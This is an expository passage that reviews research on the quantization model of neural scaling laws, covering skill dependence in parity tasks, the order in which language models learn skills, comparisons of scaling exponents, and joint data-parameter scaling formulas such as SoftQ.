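Competition for learning can delay a skill, but it doesn't make one skill necessary for another. Liu and colleagues tested for such dependence with three parity tasks. The first used two bits, the second used two others, and the third used all four. The network learned the third task right after the first two. When the researchers replaced it with a parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it. The two versions were equally common and both involved four bits, so the network must have made some use of the first two tasks.

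When the researchers made skills in the Resource model depend on one another, the model could learn rarer skills before more common ones. In one simulated chain of three skills, it learned the rarest first and the most common last, because each skill required the one before it.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, extended multitask sparse parity in the same way. In their version, compositional multitask sparse parity, an input can select several subtasks at once, and the network must compute the parity of all the task bits those subtasks use. In the main experiment, each of four basic subtasks used its own four bits, so the task combining all four required the parity of 16 bits.

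The researchers trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal shares of the four basic subtasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. They learned the basic subtasks first, although all five tasks were equally common. The researchers also trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

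This result is a clear counterexample to ordering by frequency, because raising the composite task's share of the data from a fifth to all of it made the task much harder to learn. The result also raises a problem for the definition of use frequency, since how often a skill is useful can depend on which other skills the network already has. Knowing the parity of four bits gives no clue to the parity of 16, so learning a basic subtask doesn't improve predictions on composite examples until the network can combine it with the others.

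A likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four basic parities and the second combines them. Networks with one hidden layer cannot do this, and they learned the composite task more slowly and less often, in 19 of 40 cases. That is still far better than none, so the basic subtasks must also help in some other way. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and leave open how strong such effects are in practice. Long parities are exceptionally hard to learn directly, so the task probably exaggerates the need for simpler steps.

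### Whether a skill has its own part of the network

*On the creation of narrow AI* also tests whether researchers can extract one skill from a network without the others. That would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity subtasks, each with three basic subtasks and one composite. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family's composite task and briefly trained the networks further on that task.

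The pruned network could often recover some of its performance on the second composite task too, so the two tasks shared some neurons. The amount of overlap varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks the skills could be separated cleanly. The researchers could also separate them deliberately by training the network further on the first task with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. They could then remove more neurons without harming performance on the first task, and performance on the second never recovered.

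The researchers found no clear separation of skills when they tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, to a specialist in Python code. After some further training, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. However, predicting Python code requires many skills, some of which also serve ordinary text, so the result is little evidence about individual quanta. The researchers also used a simple pruning method and did not measure what the pruned models had lost outside Python.

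A quantum could still exist without neurons of its own, for example as a pattern spread across many shared neurons. But sharing makes it harder to count quanta by dividing up a network's parameters, as in the 2023 formula for α_N.

### The order of learning in real language models

Emmy Liu of Carnegie Mellon University led a broader test on real language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed that language models acquire skills in a stable order, with composite skills after their components. They called this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis and wrote 91 tasks to test it, 53 simple and 38 composite. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another changes a word to capitals, and a composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING".

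One study tested saved checkpoints of ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to letters and words, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks.

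In 54 of 76 composite cases (71%), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components, as predicted. In 19 cases it emerged before one component (a weak inversion), and in 3 it emerged before both (a strong inversion). If the three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last in only a third of cases and first in another third.

This is good evidence for a common order but weaker evidence that composite skills depend on their components. A composite task is harder to pass than its components even if the network learns it separately. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, which is below the 80% threshold that each component has passed. The study has no equivalent of the unrelated parity task that Ziming Liu's group used to rule out such explanations.

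The inversions are not clear evidence against dependence either. All three strong ones involve giving a first letter. In the simple task, the model had to find the first letter of a whole sentence, but in the composite tasks it only had to find the first letter of a single word, which may be easier.

The agreement between models also depends on the definition of emergence. With fixed thresholds, Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.79 to 0.86 across 36 pairs of models. The average fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when they defined emergence as the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score on a task.

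They suggest that the relative definition confuses weak performance with early learning. Suppose one model's best score on a task is 8% and another's is 96%. The first reaches half its best score at 4%, which it may do early through a few lucky answers, without ever learning the task. The second reaches half its best score only when it gets 48% of the answers right. The same task then appears to be learned early in the first model and late in the second.

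That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Fixed thresholds may also inflate the agreement, because tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its ranking. Two models that failed the same hard tasks would therefore agree on those tasks even if they had learned the others in different orders.

A further experiment suggests that models have to learn to combine skills, in addition to learning the skills themselves. The researchers represented each task by a model's average internal activity while performing it, and used the learning curves of similar tasks to predict those of 26 composite tasks. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for comparison, the average error in predicted accuracy grew for every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points. Other composite tasks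 evidently provided information about the learning curves that simple tasks did not.

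## Does the power-law assumption hold, and does the model help to forecast scaling?

The 2023 derivation assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law, which need not be true even if models learn skills in a stable order. The derivation also relates the data and parameter exponents by α_D = α_N/(1+α_N), which can be checked against published scaling laws.

### Comparing the exponents

DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 has the form

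L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. DeepMind's fit gave α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28, close to the quantization model's prediction of about 0.25 for α_D.

The agreement disappeared when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They obtained α_N = 0.35 and α_D = 0.37, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. With the new α_N, the model predicts an α_D of 0.26. The gap between that prediction and the fitted value is nearly five times their combined uncertainty, if the errors in the two exponents are independent. The model also requires α_D to be smaller than α_N. The refit reverses that order, but the reversal is within the margin of error.

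The Domino model would close most of this gap. It predicts α_S = α_N, or 0.35, and training steps and data grow together if a model sees each token only once and the batch size is fixed. But 0.35 is the Resource model's upper limit, reached only if the network wastes no learning effort. The explanation also works only if learning speed is the bottleneck. If a model lacks a skill because the text has too few examples of it, faster learning doesn't help, and the 2023 data exponent still applies.

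There may be no single data exponent to predict. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the Chinchilla data with a separate curve for each model size. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they excluded two extreme outliers.

Barkeshli and colleagues also found that Michaud and colleagues had left out the irreducible loss in 2023 when they fitted an exponent α of 0.083 to six Pythia models. Including it nearly doubles α, to about 0.16, and cuts the squared error of the fit almost tenfold, although three constants are a lot to fit to six points. The predicted slope for the group sizes in the gradient experiment then becomes −1.16, which is closer to the measured −1.24, but that measurement is too uncertain to favour either prediction.

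### Where the power law comes from

Power-law frequencies produce power-law loss in several artificial problems. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs for associative memories, multitask sparse parity, and a regression task in which the neurons of a small network act as quanta. These proofs don't show that language has the same structure.

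Scaling laws can also arise without any power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined by about 50,000 random edges. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the transition probabilities follow a power law. Loss still fell as a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data, with average exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75. Exponential curves fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data.

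The quantization model does not explain this result. If each transition were a quantum, all would be about equally common, and loss would fall in a straight line as the network learned more of them. More plausibly, the network gradually improves its estimates of all the probabilities. Simply counting transitions gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1.

Exponents this large are unlike those of real language models, so the experiment does not show whether power-law frequencies explain the smaller exponents of those models. Hutter's model had already shown that other distributions can give an exponent of 1. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on sequences that reproduced only how often one token follows another in real text. These frequencies roughly follow a power law, yet the parameter exponent was 0.98, almost the same as for the random graph. The exponent was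 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real text. The slow improvement on language therefore seems to depend on longer-range structure as well as on frequencies.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive the power law that Michaud and colleagues assumed. Brill models all possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbours if the same function can handle both. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a separate subtask. If links are rare, there are many small clusters, and if they are common, one giant cluster dominates. Percolation theory, the mathematics of such random clusters, gives a power law for their sizes at the threshold between the two cases. In six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², which corresponds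 to α = 1.

Brill equates these clusters with quanta. Above the threshold, a network instead learns one complicated function with increasing precision, as in an older theory of scaling. Learning is partly gradual below the threshold too, because a network can approximate each cluster's function more or less precisely.

The predicted exponents are 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, well above the Chinchilla values. Brill treats them as limits that better training might approach, and notes that the parameter exponent would be about 0.39 if usable capacity grew in proportion to a network's width. In simulations, a nearest-neighbour method scaled as predicted, but it was given each data point's cluster. Brill did not test the theory on neural networks or on text.

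Ziming Liu, who helped to develop the quantization model, also co-wrote *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which looks for the cause of scaling in how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If superposition is weak, the network represents only the most common features and its loss depends on the total frequency of the rest, as in the quantization model. If it is strong, the network represents nearly all the features, but some loss remains, probably because they interfere with one another. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, superposition can produce a power law even when the features have no power-law structure, a case in which the quantization model's mechanism would not apply.

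Cagnetta and colleagues came closest to predicting an exponent from text. In their theory, more training data mainly helps a model to use tokens further back in the context. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its limit as n^−γ. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the estimated correlations is proportional to D^(−1/2), so the model can detect real correlations only up to a distance n* where

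(n*)^−β ∝ D^(−1/2), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Reducible loss is then proportional to (n*)^−γ, or D^(−γ/(2β)), and so

α_D = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These values predict α_D = 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141 ± 0.025. Exponents measured on transformers trained from scratch mostly agreed with these predictions.

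The quantization model has produced nothing as precise. Its only estimate of α that doesn't rely on a loss curve comes from the gradient experiment, and it allows any α_D from about 0.04 to 0.31. But Cagnetta and colleagues' theory also depends on trained models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible and they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. Their tests involved useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory covers scaling with data but not with parameters. Both accounts could be right if skills that need longer contexts are also rarer, but neither theory shows that they are.

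Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives scaling from a similar decline in uncertainty without the assumption about correlations. Dębowski doubts that theoretical derivations, including the one from quanta, can fully explain the variety of measured exponents.

### Forecasting loss

A formula can forecast well even if the theory behind it is wrong or incomplete. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and data. Increasing the data from U₁ to U₂ tokens therefore lowers the loss by

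B/U₁^(α_D) − B/U₂^(α_D)

whatever the size of the model, because the parameter term cancels out. The quantization model implies something different. A small model has no room for the rare quanta that more text would teach it, so the extra text is worth little. A large model has room and gains more.

Michaud's joint scaling law expresses this in one formula:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

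Here U counts only the unique tokens in the training set, since repeating a text adds no new examples of rare skills. The sum in brackets is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of quanta learned, and the scarcer resource contributes most to it. If either resource is unlimited, the formula reduces to the 2023 scaling law for the other. The theory fixes only these two limits. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that it does not uniquely determine the formula between them.

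Xu and colleagues proposed a modified version called SoftQ:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The extra constant ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from one resource to the other. With ρ = 1, SoftQ is the same as the quanta law. As ρ grows, the scarcer resource alone determines the loss.

To compare the formulas, they trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens of web text, for a total of 20 settings. They trained each model on the text many times over, and tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the regularization for each setting. They then fitted each formula to the 15 settings with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses in the other five. They also fitted the formulas to results from Kim and colleagues. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on losses of around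 3.

| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 settings | Held-out settings | Kim and colleagues' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had half the held-out error of the Chinchilla formula with one fewer constant, so the improvement doesn't come from extra flexibility. A formula with seven constants, designed for repeated data, did slightly worse than Chinchilla on the held-out settings. In the fitted SoftQ formula, unlike Chinchilla, larger models benefit more from additional data. Increasing the data from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss in SoftQ by about 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.35 for both.

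This is good evidence that the value of data depends on model size, but weaker evidence for quanta. The relation between the two exponents is built into both the quanta law and SoftQ, so fitting them doesn't test it. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper proposed a formula that couples parameters and data but leaves both exponents free. Adding an irreducible loss to that formula and imposing the quanta relation turns it into SoftQ with ρ = 1 + α. Xu and colleagues did not compare SoftQ with the version that leaves the exponents free, so their results don't show whether the relation itself improves the forecasts. The Chinchilla formula is also a fairly weak baseline. On DeepMind's own data, Barkeshli and colleagues almost halved its squared error on held-out runs by using a generic neural network with no built-in theory of scaling.

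The fitted constants are hard to interpret as facts about language. The quanta law gave α = 0.14 on Xu and colleagues' results and 0.50 on Kim and colleagues', although both groups used text from the same web collection. If α described how often skills are needed in that text, the two values should be similar. The experiments probably cover too narrow a range to separate α from the irreducible loss, which was 0.31 in one SoftQ fit and 2.44 in the other. Two fits that work well within their own range can therefore give very different predictions for much larger models.

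The range is narrow, because the held-out settings had only a third more data than the largest ones used for fitting, while leading language models train on trillions of tokens. Within this range, Xu and colleagues used SoftQ to estimate the benefit of a training method that adds a second loss on partly masked text. They estimated that with 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text. With the original quanta law, the estimate is between 1.4 and 1.5 times.

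The joint law may also explain why the prediction of the Chinchilla exponents failed. At a fixed model size, the law has no single data exponent. With α = 0.35, the apparent exponent is 0.26 when data is very scarce and rises towards 0.74 as the model runs out of capacity. The values of 0.3 to 0.6 that Barkeshli and colleagues found at different model sizes lie within this range. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the additive formula, and fitting the joint law to the Chinchilla data could test this.

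### Forecasting abilities

In 2023 Michaud and his co-authors suggested a more ambitious use of the quantization model. If researchers could measure how often a skill helps to predict the training text, they could forecast the scale at which language models would acquire it. Under the quantization model, a skill ten times rarer than one whose threshold is known should take ten times as much data to learn or, if data is plentiful, about 5.6 times as many parameters (with α = 0.34).

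It appears that nobody has made such a forecast for a language model, and that no AI forecasting organisation has based a published forecast on the quantization model. A forecaster would first have to identify the quanta behind an ability and count the tokens on which they help, and no reliable method exists for either step. Frequency may also be a poor predictor of when a model learns a skill, because learning time is not always proportional to rarity and some skills depend on others.

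"Skill" has a different meaning in some other forecasts. *Sloth* (Polo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a few broad abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, explain a language model's scores on many benchmarks. These abilities improve with model size and training data, more efficiently in some model families than in others. The method estimates them from published scores, so a forecaster has to train fewer models in each family. Because it needs no data on how often a skill occurs in the training text and doesn't assume that a model learns anything all at once, its forecasts could succeed or fail whether or not quanta exist.

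Michaud has also pointed out a limit on what loss curves can reveal about abilities. A model could miss a fixed share of all quanta without any change in its scaling exponent. Suppose that a model learns quanta in order up to the nth but always misses a share f of them, common and rare alike. The 2023 formula then becomes

L_n ≈ a + f(b − a) + (1 − f)(b − a) n^−α / (αZ)

The exponent is still α, but the loss levels off at a higher value. Anyone fitting the curve would mistake the extra term, f(b − a), for part of the irreducible loss. With f = 0.1, a forecast of average loss could be accurate at every scale even though the models always lacked a tenth of the skills. If the model missed a larger share of the rare quanta than of the common ones, the exponent could change, which would be some sign of the problem. Otherwise, detecting the missing skills from loss alone would require an independent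 estimate of how predictable the text is.
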